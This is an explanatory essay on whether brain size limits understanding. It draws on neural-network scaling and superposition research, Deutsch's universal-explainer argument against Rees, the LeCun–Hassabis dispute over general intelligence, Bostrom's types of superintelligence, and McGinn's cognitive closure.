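A larger brain may store more patterns to compare with the new one. Alexander doubts that this is the explanation, because someone who practises on thousands of such puzzles will have stored far more patterns than a very intelligent beginner, and the beginner may still do better. He considers several other answers, some from a friend, and research on artificial networks helps make them more precise.

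The simplest explanation for why larger networks perform better is that they can represent more complicated relationships. A common kind of unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. Adding up many such units produces a line with many bends, which can follow a curve. If two straight pieces approximate the curve *y* = *x*² between 0 and 1, the largest error is about 0.06, and with ten pieces it falls to 0.0025. A network with too few units can't get close to a complicated curve, however long it trains.

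This limits what a network can do in one pass. A program can do more by running the same network many times and saving the results in between, as TRM does, so a small network isn't necessarily limited to a small range of tasks.

### Crowded concepts

Alexander's best guess is that small networks have to cram too many concepts into too few neurons, which researchers call superposition. A layer of a network represents a concept as a pattern of activity across its units. Each pattern can be pictured as a direction in a space with one dimension per unit. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. Any further concepts have to overlap with existing ones, so activating "dog" also slightly activates "teapot".

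Superposition works because most concepts are irrelevant most of the time. Suppose a single unit is positive for "dog" and negative for "teapot". If each concept appears in 1% of texts, independently of the other, both appear in only 0.01%, and the network can tell them apart in nearly all the rest. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that reading both concepts back from one unit requires a unit with a threshold. A purely linear method would lose at least half of the information about each.

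*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies how this crowding depends on size. If many concepts share a layer of width *m*, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√*m*. In a layer of 1,000 units, that is about 3%, which is negligible. But if 30 concepts are active at once, their overlaps add up to random interference of about 17%. With the same 30 concepts in a layer of 250 units, the interference would be about 35%. This might be why size helps with difficult puzzles, which require keeping track of many things at once. Alexander similarly suggests that less crowded neurons could let a person search for longer before losing the problem in noise.

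In Liu and colleagues' small test networks, the error came mostly from the square of the overlap, so doubling the width halved the error. They then looked at four families of real language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on size was inversely proportional to the width raised to the power of 0.91, close to the power of 1 they had predicted. Doubling the width requires many more parameters, though, about 5.7 times as many in the Chinchilla models.

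The match is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that crowding causes the scaling laws. Another theory also predicts that loss is inversely proportional to width. In that theory, the units all do the same job with random errors, and a wider network averages more of the errors away. Liu and colleagues argue that this applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. Their test networks left out most of a language model's components, so their results don't show how much of the loss comes from processing concepts and how much from storing them.

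Crowding concepts together, or superposition, can also help a network. Among test networks of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower loss, because representing many concepts imperfectly was better than leaving most of them out. A wider network can keep the same concepts with less interference.

### Easier learning

The third explanation, from Alexander's friend, is that a larger network finds good solutions more easily. Suppose each small part of a network starts with random parameters and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being close to something useful. A network with 100 parts has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such part, while a network with 10,000 is almost certain to. Training can then strengthen the useful part and weaken the others. The friend calls this speculative, but it fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that larger models learn more from each token.

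### Do the same laws apply to brains?

Making an artificial neural network larger can improve its performance even when nothing else about the design changes. This makes it more plausible that the small correlation between brain volume and IQ is partly due to volume itself, but it can't prove this.

If the 2020 scaling law applied to neurons, Alexander's 50% increase would cut the loss by only 3%. An increase of one standard deviation in brain volume, about 12%, would cut it by less than 1%. Nobody knows how to convert these figures into IQ points, and a small fall in loss can bring a noticeable improvement on tests. But such small gains would fit the finding that brain volume explains little of the difference in intelligence between people.

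People with larger brains don't get more years of experience, so the closest comparison is with networks that grow while the amount of training text stays fixed. The gains from growing them soon diminish. However, a larger brain might learn more from the same experience, as larger networks do. That could help explain why people with larger brains do slightly better on tests, but nobody has measured it.

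Brains also learn from far fewer words than language models do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day for ten years hears 73 million, while Chinchilla trained on about 19,000 times as many tokens. Children also see, touch and move around, and they start with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so the word count leaves out much of what helps them learn. Still, a curve fitted to networks that need so much more text may be a poor guide to brains.

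Crowding may happen in brains too, since single neurons often respond to several things. But Shi and colleagues point out that single units can also do this in a network without crowding, if its concepts are at right angles to one another and each is spread across several units. To find out whether people with more neurons have less crowded concepts, researchers would have to record from a large share of the neurons in many living people, which they can't yet do.

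## Can human minds already understand everything that can be understood?

Nobody knows whether people could understand everything that any other mind could. David Deutsch argues that they could, given enough time and memory. He is probably right that extra speed and memory alone wouldn't give another mind ideas that people could never follow. But his conclusion also requires that no explanation be beyond the human way of creating them, and he hasn't shown that. Intelligence here means the ability to create and understand explanations. IQ tests and benchmarks don't measure the limits of that ability, so the dispute rests mostly on arguments.

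### Rees's chimpanzee

Deutsch was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, who was interviewed in Prospect's *Cosmic man* (2010). Rees said there was no particular reason why brains that evolved for life on the African savannah should be able to understand the deepest levels of reality. Some aspects of reality might be beyond us, he said, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. He added that creatures alive when the sun dies, 6 billion years from now, could be as different from us as we are from bacteria.

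Later that year, Rees wrote in the New Statesman (2010) that physicists might never understand the nature of space and time because the mathematics is too hard. He guessed that people would reach their limits sooner with very complex systems, above all our own brains. He thought computers might still make discoveries by "brute force", so people could learn that something was true without understanding why.

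Rees only claims that such limits could exist. The chimpanzee example shows that some minds can't understand some truths, but it doesn't show that human minds have this limitation.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch sets out his answer in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Brains are universal computers, so they can run any program if they have enough time and memory.
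2. The only limits that hardware can put on thinking are therefore limits of speed and memory.
3. Technology can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. Someone might still claim that certain things are explicable only to superhuman minds, however much speed and memory people add. Deutsch says this amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.
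5. So people can understand anything that any other mind can.

Deutsch calls a being with this ability a universal explainer. He thinks an artificial mind as general as ours would also be one, and could understand the same things we can.

He anticipates the objection that other minds might have special hardware for, say, mathematical insight. He replies that any such hardware would have to affect the rest of the brain through electrical and chemical signals. A computer could work out which signals the hardware would send, and an implant could send them. Someone born without the hardware could then have the same insight.

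### Does a brain have enough memory?

No real brain is universal in the strict sense, because a universal computer needs unlimited storage. Deutsch accepts this, and told Patel that "any program" excludes programs that need too much time or memory. His conclusion therefore depends on the third step, that technology can supply whatever the brain lacks.

Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. Paper and computers provide almost unlimited storage, but people still have to take in the contents a little at a time. These tools can store an idea, but whether they can help someone understand it is a separate question. Implants might work better, but nobody has built one that makes a person think a thousand times faster.

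Suppose engineers connect a person's brain to a device with a thousand times its capacity, and the combined system understands something no human ever has. It would be hard to say whose understanding had improved. Deutsch would say that a human now understands it. But the original brain is only about 0.1% of the system, so one could also say that a superhuman mind understands it, with a human brain as one of its parts. The third step suggests that people could become minds with greater capacity, which Rees could accept without changing his view of the brains we have now.

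Because its memory is finite, a brain can't store a complete record of its own state and also store anything else. Deutsch similarly says that no computer could simulate the whole universe, partly because it would have to simulate itself. But understanding how something works rarely requires a complete record of its state. An engineer can understand a memory chip without knowing whether its four-billionth bit is a 0 or a 1.

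### Does running any program mean finding the right one?

A laptop is also a universal computer, apart from its limited storage, but it will never come up with the theory of evolution unless someone gives it a program that can. Deutsch agrees that universal hardware isn't enough. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that people differ from apes because people can create new explanations by making guesses and criticising them.

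His conclusion therefore requires two kinds of universality. The brain must be able to run any program, and the human mind, which is the program it already runs, must be able to reach any explanation. Turing proved that a machine can have the first kind, but nobody has proved anything similar about explanations or defined "explanation" precisely enough to attempt a proof.

Deutsch thinks people made a jump to universality. One example of such a jump in his book is number systems. Someone who makes a mark for every sheep will eventually run out of space or patience, and Roman numerals need new symbols for larger numbers. But the ten digits we use now can express every whole number. An eleventh digit would make some numbers shorter without adding any new ones. If explanation works like this, a mind that can create explanations at all could improve only in speed and memory.

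We can't check that a person could think of every explanation in the way we can check that ten digits are enough to write any whole number, because we can't list all the explanations.

In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch also points out that human and chimpanzee DNA differ very little, so the information behind our ability to explain things must fit into that small difference. This supports the idea that a small change can greatly increase what a mind can understand. But it makes it easier to imagine that another small change could do the same. Deutsch can rule that out only if he already knows that human minds can understand everything that can be understood.

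Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, describes the pursuit of understanding as a search through a space of ideas that is far too large to search completely. People therefore depend on good guesses, and human guesses might consistently miss some good ideas. For example, someone who looks only for arithmetic patterns could spend years on the sequence 3, 3, 5, 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, 4, 3, because the numbers are the lengths of the words "one", "two", "three" and so on.

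But anyone who reads English understands the answer as soon as they hear it. Failing to find an explanation is therefore different from being unable to understand it. People might be unable to discover certain explanations but able to learn them from a mind that had discovered them. Deutsch's claim about understanding is more plausible than his claim about discovery.

### Could an ape's brain run a human mind?

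Deutsch applies the distinction between hardware and software to apes, telling Patel he would guess that an ape's brain could run a human mind. An ape has much less memory than a person and lacks any specialised parts that human brains may have, but he argues that we don't fully use either. For example, someone having a conversation isn't using their knowledge of how to play the piano. Transferring the mind would require intricate changes to the ape's neurons. He also says it would be highly immoral, because it would deliberately create a person with a deficient brain.

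The number of neurons may not be the main obstacle to chimpanzees understanding what humans can. Some people manage with half a cortex after surgery, and a chimpanzee's whole cortex has nearly as many neurons as that half, though the remaining half still has human wiring.

The intricate changes could amount to rebuilding the ape's cortex to a human design. The experiment would then show that a small human brain can support a human mind, which is less surprising. Installing a program on a computer doesn't change its circuits, but learning physically changes the connections in a brain, so it isn't clear which changes to an ape's brain would count as software and which as hardware.

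If Deutsch is right, Rees's comparison is much weaker. The chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory because its brain runs the wrong program, not because its brain is too small. Humans might already have the right program, so an alien with a larger brain wouldn't necessarily understand things we can't.

### Are IQ differences mostly software?

As a harder case, Patel asked whether people with the lowest level of literacy could understand quantum computing, the field Deutsch helped to found. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24% of American adults were at that level, which meant they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip.

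Deutsch said they could, unless they had serious brain defects. If the problem affects as many as 24% of people, he said, it is "definitely software". By software he means knowledge, habits and interests, including whether someone wants to learn. He compared these people to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Nothing about the friend's brain prevents him from learning it, and he probably would if he had to move to China. Deutsch thinks a person who can't read a driving licence is in effect from a different culture, and would have to learn much of ours before understanding quantum computing.

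This seems too confident. A common problem can still be a hardware problem, such as the need for reading glasses after 50, so we can't conclude from the size of the group that its difficulties come from software.

Patel's main evidence that hardware affects intelligence was that identical twins raised in different families have similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch replied that researchers can't control for everything. He suggested that IQ might depend on how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might unknowingly respond to something in the child's appearance. Identical twins would then get similar treatment in different homes. This is possible, but if it were true, unrelated children who look alike should also have similar IQs, and Deutsch offered no evidence that they do.

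He also says that software can be genetic, meaning that people are born with it but can change it. This makes his view compatible with the twin studies but harder to test, because almost any inherited difference could count as software that nobody has yet learned to change.

Brain size explains only a small share of the differences in IQ, so most of them could still be due to software in Deutsch's sense, though nobody has shown that they are. The comparisons between siblings suggest that a larger brain does raise scores slightly, and other features of the brain may matter too.

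Even a complete explanation of IQ wouldn't settle what people can understand. Suppose hardware caused every difference in IQ. A person with a low score might still understand quantum computing after 20 years of good teaching, even if someone with a high score needed only two. The only way to find out would be to teach such a person for 20 years.

History gives Deutsch's view some support. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* argues that prehistoric people had adequate brains but lived in cultures that suppressed new ideas, so almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. Suppression may not be the main reason for the delay, but people probably could have learned algebra long before anyone invented it. So the fact that people have never understood something is weak evidence that they can't.

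### Is a limit on understanding supernatural?

In the fourth step of his argument, Deutsch has to rule out any limit on understanding that more speed and memory can't remove. He thinks believing that only superhumans can explain some things is arbitrary in the same way as believing in gods. The ancient Greeks explained winter by saying that the goddess Persephone had to spend part of each year in the underworld. He argues that if we accept that people can never understand some things, we have no good reason to reject such myths.

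When Patel asked for a reason to think that no interesting problem is insoluble, Deutsch said his view is philosophical and no experiment could refute it. He argued that each particular claim of a limit is a bad explanation. Someone could claim just as justifiably that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and would behave just like him for the next few minutes. To show that something is impossible, you have to explain why, as Turing did for the problem of predicting whether programs will stop.

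This is good advice about particular puzzles. The claim that humans will never understand consciousness, for example, shouldn't persuade anyone to stop trying unless it comes with a reason. But it is a much weaker argument against the possibility that some limit exists. Dogs can't understand calculus, even though calculus isn't supernatural. Similarly, a truth could have a natural explanation that human minds can't form, a condition philosophers call cognitive closure. Deutsch would answer that people, unlike dogs, are universal explainers, but that is what he is trying to prove.

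The claim that humans can understand everything needs an explanation as much as the claim that they can't. Deutsch's explanation is the jump to universality, which is so far a conjecture.

In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the science journalist John Horgan argues that Rees's view is more scientific because we are animals, designed by natural selection to reproduce, not to understand black holes. He thinks physics is already reaching our limits, since most people and even most physicists can't make sense of quantum mechanics. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense if there are many universes, but Horgan says very few other physicists find this convincing.

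Evolution is a weak reason to expect some limits to human understanding. Intel designed the 4004 processor for a desk calculator, and it eventually ran Linux. A thing's original purpose doesn't determine everything it can do, especially if it is a universal computer. We didn't evolve to understand quantum mechanics either, but people discovered the theory and used it to build lasers. Physicists still disagree about what the theory means, but that doesn't show they can't settle the question.

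### Problems that would outlast the universe

Deutsch has already set aside problems that take too long. He gave Patel the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. With *n* cities, there are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible routes, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. That makes about 60 quadrillion routes for 20 cities and about 7 × 10<sup>79</sup> for 60 cities, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

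In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues against setting such problems aside, because some differences in quantity are so large that we have to treat them as differences in kind. A person can read a 400-page book, but nothing could ever read every possible 400-page book, even though the two tasks differ only in quantity. Aaronson is a computer scientist who studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

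He uses an example from a 1956 letter by the logician Kurt Gödel. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether a statement has a proof that fits into 1,000 binary digits. The question is computable because a computer could try all 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations, but the stars would have burned out long before it finished.

Greater speed hardly helps with a search like this. A mind that worked a billion times as fast could search through proofs only about 30 digits longer in the same time, because 2<sup>30</sup> is about a billion. By comparison, the usual school method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, so the faster mind could multiply numbers with about 32,000 times as many digits.

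These limits also apply to superhuman minds if they have to search the same way. They give us reason to doubt that anyone will ever understand everything, but not to doubt that some other mind could understand much more than we can. A superhuman mind would do better by finding a better method. For example, programmers have found the best route through tens of thousands of points with methods that rule out enormous numbers of routes without trying them.

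Some problems may have no such shortcut. Computer scientists use P for the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, meaning roughly that the time needed doesn't grow too fast as the problem gets larger. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed answer. Sudoku on grids of any size is in NP, because a completed grid is easy to check even if it was hard to fill in. Nearly all experts believe that some problems in NP aren't in P, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson says that if they were wrong, it would be as if anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

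If the experts are right, Deutsch's position is slightly stronger in one way. A superhuman mind might discover proofs that no person could have found, but people could still check them if they were short enough. Checking each line is a reasonable start towards understanding why a theorem is true, though it isn't the same thing.

Deutsch also concedes that many mathematical statements are undecidable, meaning no proof can settle them. He doesn't think this limits our understanding of physics. If a law of nature contained an undecidable function, physicists could call it *f*(*x*), write it into the law and study its properties, even though they couldn't calculate its values. Their predictions would be worse, but they would still understand the law. This is reasonable, but it narrows the claim, because "everything that can be understood" no longer includes every fact about the world.

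### Are human minds general at all?

In December 2025 two of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist and that people are under an illusion when they think they have it. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his main example, that people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

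Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said the brain is approximately a Turing machine, so it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that creatures who evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

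In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people can adapt remarkably well, but only to the sorts of tasks they evolved to handle. They say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, and say that even if it is, its time, memory and attention are finite, so "we handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They think people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

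Much of this dispute comes from confusing how well a mind performs with the range of things it can do at all. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions before each move and needs 1,000 simple steps for each one. A person doing one step a second with pencil and paper would take about 32 years to make a move and about 1,300 years to make 40. LeCun is therefore right that people can't play chess like a computer in any useful sense, but Hassabis is also right that a person with enough time and paper could do everything the program does.

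The argument about blind spots is also weaker than it sounds, because people can understand tasks they do badly and discover things they can't perceive. Goldfeder and colleagues mention that some animals navigate by echoes much better than we do, but people worked out how bats do it and built sonar.

### How many functions can a brain hold?

Goldfeder and colleagues also say that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of the unimaginably vast space of possible functions, or rules that give an output for every input. They don't calculate the numbers, but doing so is easy for simple cases.

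A grid of *n* squares, each black or white, can show 2<sup>*n*</sup> different pictures. A function could answer yes or no for each picture. If the answers follow no pattern, the only way to store the function is to list them all, which takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> bits, one for each picture.

At 4.7 bits per synapse, 100 trillion synapses could store about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. That is enough for one arbitrary function on a grid of 48 squares, which needs 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, but not quite enough for one on 49 squares, which needs 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup>. With 150 trillion synapses, the function on 49 squares would just fit. So a brain that used all its synapses for this could store one arbitrary function on a grid of about seven squares by seven.

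A brain with twice as much storage could handle one more square. An eight-by-eight grid would need about 26,000 times the storage that 150 trillion synapses provide.

This confirms that people can represent only a tiny share of all functions, but the same is true of every other physical mind. If every atom in the observable universe stored one bit, together they could hold an arbitrary function for only about 265 squares, too few for a 17 by 17 grid, which has 289. Counting functions therefore doesn't show that human minds are unusually limited or that a larger mind could understand important things that we can't.

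It also counts mostly functions that nobody would want to understand. A table answering "Does the picture have more black squares than white?" for every picture on the seven-by-seven grid would need 2<sup>49</sup> entries, but the rule fits into one sentence and works just as well on a grid with a billion squares. An explanation usually replaces a huge table with a short rule, so a mind that looks for explanations doesn't need to store the table.

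Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about machine learning in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*. According to the theorem in their title, all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. On yes-or-no questions, they all get an average of 50% of unseen cases right, no better than tossing a coin. This is because most possible problems have no pattern, so knowing the answers for a million pictures wouldn't help you predict the answer for the next one.

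They measure patterns with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the string itself. The chance that a random string has a program at least *k* bits shorter than itself is at most 2<sup>1−*k*</sup>. For 21 bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary text (24 bits), that limit is about one in a million.

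Real data is different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the correct answers in many datasets, and often saved far more space than chance could explain. They also turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into pictures and gave them to networks designed to recognise images. These networks fitted the correct answers better than they fitted random answers. Problems that look unrelated seem to share enough structure for one kind of learner to handle many of them.

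This is a good reply to the argument from counting functions, but it doesn't prove that people can understand everything. The researchers tested datasets that people had chosen to collect and label, and people may prefer subjects where they already see some order. The results also show only that the answers have patterns, not that a person could understand them.

An explanation could also be much shorter than the facts it explains and still be too long for anyone to learn. In an interview, LeCun (2026) raises the possibility of using artificial intelligence to model cells, or pathways within them, that are "too complex for a single human to understand". If the shortest good account of a cell filled a billion pages, a person reading 100 pages an hour, day and night, would need over 1,100 years to read it.

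Deutsch would probably answer that a good explanation leaves out most of the detail. In his book he points out that we can understand why a kettle boils without tracking a single molecule of water. We can do this because the water as a whole follows simple rules of its own. Cells also follow some simple rules, but nobody knows whether there are enough of them for us to understand cells in the same way.

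Some truths in chess may have no simple explanation. Computers have worked out the best play for every position with up to seven pieces, and in one of them the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. Even grandmasters can't say what many of those moves are for. A better mind might see a reason they have missed. But if the only reason for a move is that the computer tried the alternatives and they were worse, there is nothing more for any mind to understand.

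### Faster minds and better minds

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals. The third kind is made up of many smaller minds working together.

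Bostrom thinks that the quality of thinking may matter even when speed and numbers don't help. One brilliant novelist can write a book that an office building full of mediocre ones never could. He also points out that some people lack a specific ability, such as recognising tunes, but otherwise think normally. We may all lack other useful abilities, and we might not notice.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch considers the worry that artificial minds could become so much better at thinking that people would be like insects to them. He replies that all thinking is computation, and that any universal computer can imitate the computations of any other. In his view, they can differ only in speed and memory, and technology can equalise both.

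But imitating a better mind isn't obviously the same as having its thoughts. A person could follow its program by hand for a million years and produce a brilliant proof without understanding any of it. Deutsch's argument depends on people being able to learn the better mind's explanations, and being able to imitate it isn't enough to show that they can.

A difference in quality can also be so large that no realistic increase in speed would make up for it. Suppose a good thinker has a 1 in 10 chance of guessing the right idea in any minute, and a poor one has a 1 in a million chance. On average, the good thinker needs ten minutes and the poor one about two years. Suppose a problem requires five such ideas at once, and there is no sign of progress until all five are right. The good thinker then needs 10<sup>5</sup> minutes, or about ten weeks. The poor one needs 10<sup>30</sup> minutes, about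 a hundred trillion times the age of the universe.

Deutsch could call this a difference in speed, because the poor thinker would eventually reach the same understanding. In practice, it would look just like a difference in range.

He could also say that the poor thinker can improve, because good guessing depends on knowledge and people can learn more. A teenager who has learned algebra can solve problems in minutes that took ancient mathematicians much longer. The better mind could also publish its five ideas, and other people might learn them in an afternoon.

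Bostrom grants part of this, arguing that people may be able to reach whatever a superintelligence could reach by building one. But it doesn't follow that they would understand what it found. Deutsch expects that they could, and this could be tested by having a superintelligence try to teach them. If intelligent, patient students kept failing to understand after decades of good teaching, that would count against his view, although he could still blame the teaching.

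## Are some truths closed to human minds because of how they are built?

Some truths may well be closed to human minds, but nobody has shown this for any important explanation. Philosophers who hold this view think people can form only certain kinds of concepts, and that some true theories need other kinds. If so, more time, more memory or a larger brain of the same design might not help. Critics reply that a limited mind can still find true theories, including ones that never feel natural to it. Intelligence here means the ability to form concepts and theories, and no test shows how far that ability extends.

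In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that he suspected the universe was "not only queerer than we suppose, but queerer than we can suppose". Later writers tried to explain what about human minds could make him right.

### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which people can solve in principle, and mysteries, which they can't. How parents pass on their traits was a problem, since people eventually solved it by discovering the structure of DNA. Chomsky bases the idea of mysteries partly on his theory of language. Children work out the grammar of their language from surprisingly few examples, so he thinks they are born expecting certain kinds of grammar. Those expectations would also stop them from picking up a language whose grammar was very different. He suggests that people also have a built-in ability to form scientific theories,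 which lets them reach some theories but not others. Alien scientists with a different ability might find our mysteries simple.

The comparison with language is less discouraging than it sounds. The philosopher Michael Vlerick points out in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (2014) that a fixed kind of grammar restricts how people say things, but not necessarily what they can say. Adults also learn programming languages that no child would pick up from conversation.

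In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more generally that anything that learns, unlike a brick, must have some mental structure built in. He found it hard to see how that structure could fail to restrict what the learner can believe. He also thought that people are born with all their basic concepts and can make new ones only by combining them. Combination can produce infinitely many concepts and still leave some out. For example, strings of the ten digits, Deutsch's example of universality, can express every whole number but can't express a half without a decimal point or a fraction bar.

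Vlerick accepts that human minds are restricted but denies that they must therefore miss some truths, because there is often more than one way to represent the same thing. Suppose one creature describes a point on a square map with two coordinates. Another names the quarter of the map that contains the point, then the quarter of that quarter, and so on. The second creature might be unable to understand coordinates, but it can still locate any point as precisely as it likes. After ten steps, it has narrowed the position down to a square 1/1,024 as wide as the map. The example shows that a restricted mind needn't be closed to any truths, though Vlerick acknowledges that human minds may still be closed to some.

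### Why might consciousness be beyond us?

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known version of this view in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory.

He imagines a mind that can form concepts only by copying what it has perceived, as the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought human minds did. It could notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder when it gets hotter, and wonder why. But because it can't perceive molecules, it could never arrive at the explanation, even though that explanation is perfectly natural.

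McGinn thinks people are in the same position with consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how the brain produces conscious experience. He then argues that we can't discover P either by examining our own experience or by studying the brain.

Examining your own experience tells you what pain is like, but not how your brain produces it. McGinn also argues that if we had a full theory of how brains produce experience, we would understand how a bat's brain produces the experience of navigating by echoes, and so we would know what that experience is like. He concludes that we can't have the full theory, because people can't form a concept of an experience so unlike their own, just as someone born blind can't form a concept of how red looks. At most, this argument rules out a theory that covers every species, since we might still explain our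 own experience. The argument also works only if explaining how a brain produces an experience would tell us what the experience is like, which isn't obvious.

When we study the brain, our senses show us spatial properties, such as its shape and texture. McGinn can't imagine any such property that would make the brain's link with consciousness intelligible. He thinks that even when scientists go beyond what they can perceive, they stay close to it, as when they conceived of molecules by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. They also introduce new properties only to explain what they have observed. Since physical events have physical explanations, observing a brain would never force anyone to mention consciousness or the property that explains it.

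This last step is the weakest. Researchers who study consciousness observe brains and also ask people what they are experiencing, then look for a theory that accounts for both kinds of evidence. McGinn could reply that such a theory would merely list which brain states go with which experiences. That may be true of existing theories, but he would need to show that it is true of every possible one.

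### Truths that no mind could know

McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some minds can solve it and others can't, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could. Arithmetic, for example, is relatively closed because humans can do it and armadillos can't. He leaves open which kind of closure applies to the problem of consciousness. He thinks a mind that solved that problem might have to think about brains and experiences without relying on perception or introspection, somewhat as we think about numbers.

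A few truths are logically impossible for any mind to know. Suppose an even number of raindrops fell on London on 1 January 1800, and nobody ever knows this. Then the statement "the number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" is true. But nobody can know it, because anyone who did would know that the number was even, which would make the second half false. *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) contrasts statements like this with a limit that comes from finite attention and memory. Someone might be able to grasp two statements separately but not combined. More memory could make the combined statement graspable, but no improvement to a mind could make the raindrop statement knowable. The raindrop statement doesn't explain anything, so it doesn't contradict the claim that people can understand every explanation.

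### Would a larger brain help?

McGinn writes in a footnote that consciousness will still baffle our descendants, however large their frontal lobes become, if they form their concepts from perception and introspection. He thinks the missing theory may be fairly simple, because consciousness appeared early in evolution, long before language. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, published in the London Review of Books, Fodor suggests that we may not be smart enough for the problem, or may be "smart in the wrong way", and says that these may come to the same thing. The difference matters for brain size, however, because more neurons are much more likely to help a mind that isn't smart enough than one that is smart in the wrong way.

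*A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026) makes it easier to see how a mind could be stuck for reasons other than size. It describes a mind by the concepts it has from the start and by rules that let it add a new concept once it has the prerequisites. A child who knows addition, for example, can follow a lesson that explains multiplication as repeated addition. Write cl(*S*) for everything that a mind can reach from a set of concepts *S* by applying its rules until they add nothing new. Then

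$$\mathrm{cl}(\mathrm{cl}(S)) = \mathrm{cl}(S),$$

which means that once a mind has reached everything it can, going through the rules again won't take it any further.

Suppose a mind starts with concept A and has only two rules, that A leads to B and that B and C together lead to D. It will reach B and stop, because nothing leads to C. A larger memory would let it store more examples of A and B, but it would still never reach D. One extra rule, from B to C, would give it all four concepts. Nobody knows which rules human minds have, though Deutsch would say that ours lead to every concept.

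McGinn's own examples make it hard to dismiss size completely. He says that a monkey's mind may be open to things that a rat's isn't, and ours to things that a monkey's isn't, and brain size increases in the same order. The neuron counts suggest that much of the difference between us and monkeys is growth. Enough growth may bring new kinds of concepts, or those concepts may have come from changes in wiring that happened along the way. If only the wiring mattered, enlarging today's brain would leave us closed to the same things.

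McGinn's later essay *Cognitive Closure Generalized* extends closure to perception, attention, memory, language, logic, mathematics and even emotion. We can't see behind us, attend to everything at once or follow a sentence with too many nested clauses. He calls it a biological law that every organism is built to know some things and not others. He thinks the likely reason is that abilities use up resources, so evolution provides the ones animals need and not the ones that would merely be nice to have.

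This makes closure sound more ordinary, but it also weakens the claim. Hardly anyone doubts that attention and memory are limited, but those are mostly limits on performance that a larger brain or written notes might ease. The 1989 argument was about concepts that neither could supply. The energy explanation also fits badly with the footnote about frontal lobes, because if scarce energy limits us, a brain with more energy could have fewer limits. McGinn says closure doesn't seem to affect anything vital to know, but bacteria killed people for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone could see one.

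### Can people have a true theory that they can't grasp?

The main reply to McGinn is that he confuses two meanings of "understand". Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, say that people understand something representationally if they have an accurate and connected account of it, and understand a theory psychologically if it makes intuitive sense to them. Someone can perfectly understand a false theory in the psychological sense, such as the ancient theory that the sun goes round the earth.

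There are therefore four possible situations, not just success and failure.

| | A theory makes intuitive sense to us | The true theory never makes intuitive sense to us |
|---|---|---|
| We can reach the true theory | We have the truth and grasp it | We have the truth but can't grasp it |
| We can't reach the true theory | We grasp a false theory and think we have succeeded | We are closed to the truth in both senses |

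McGinn puts consciousness in the bottom right of the table, and philosophers who claim to have explained it in the bottom left. He concludes that the true theory is out of reach because the problem is bewildering and nothing we can imagine would make sense of it. Vlerick and Boudry argue that this evidence doesn't rule out the top right, since people might find the theory and still be bewildered by it.

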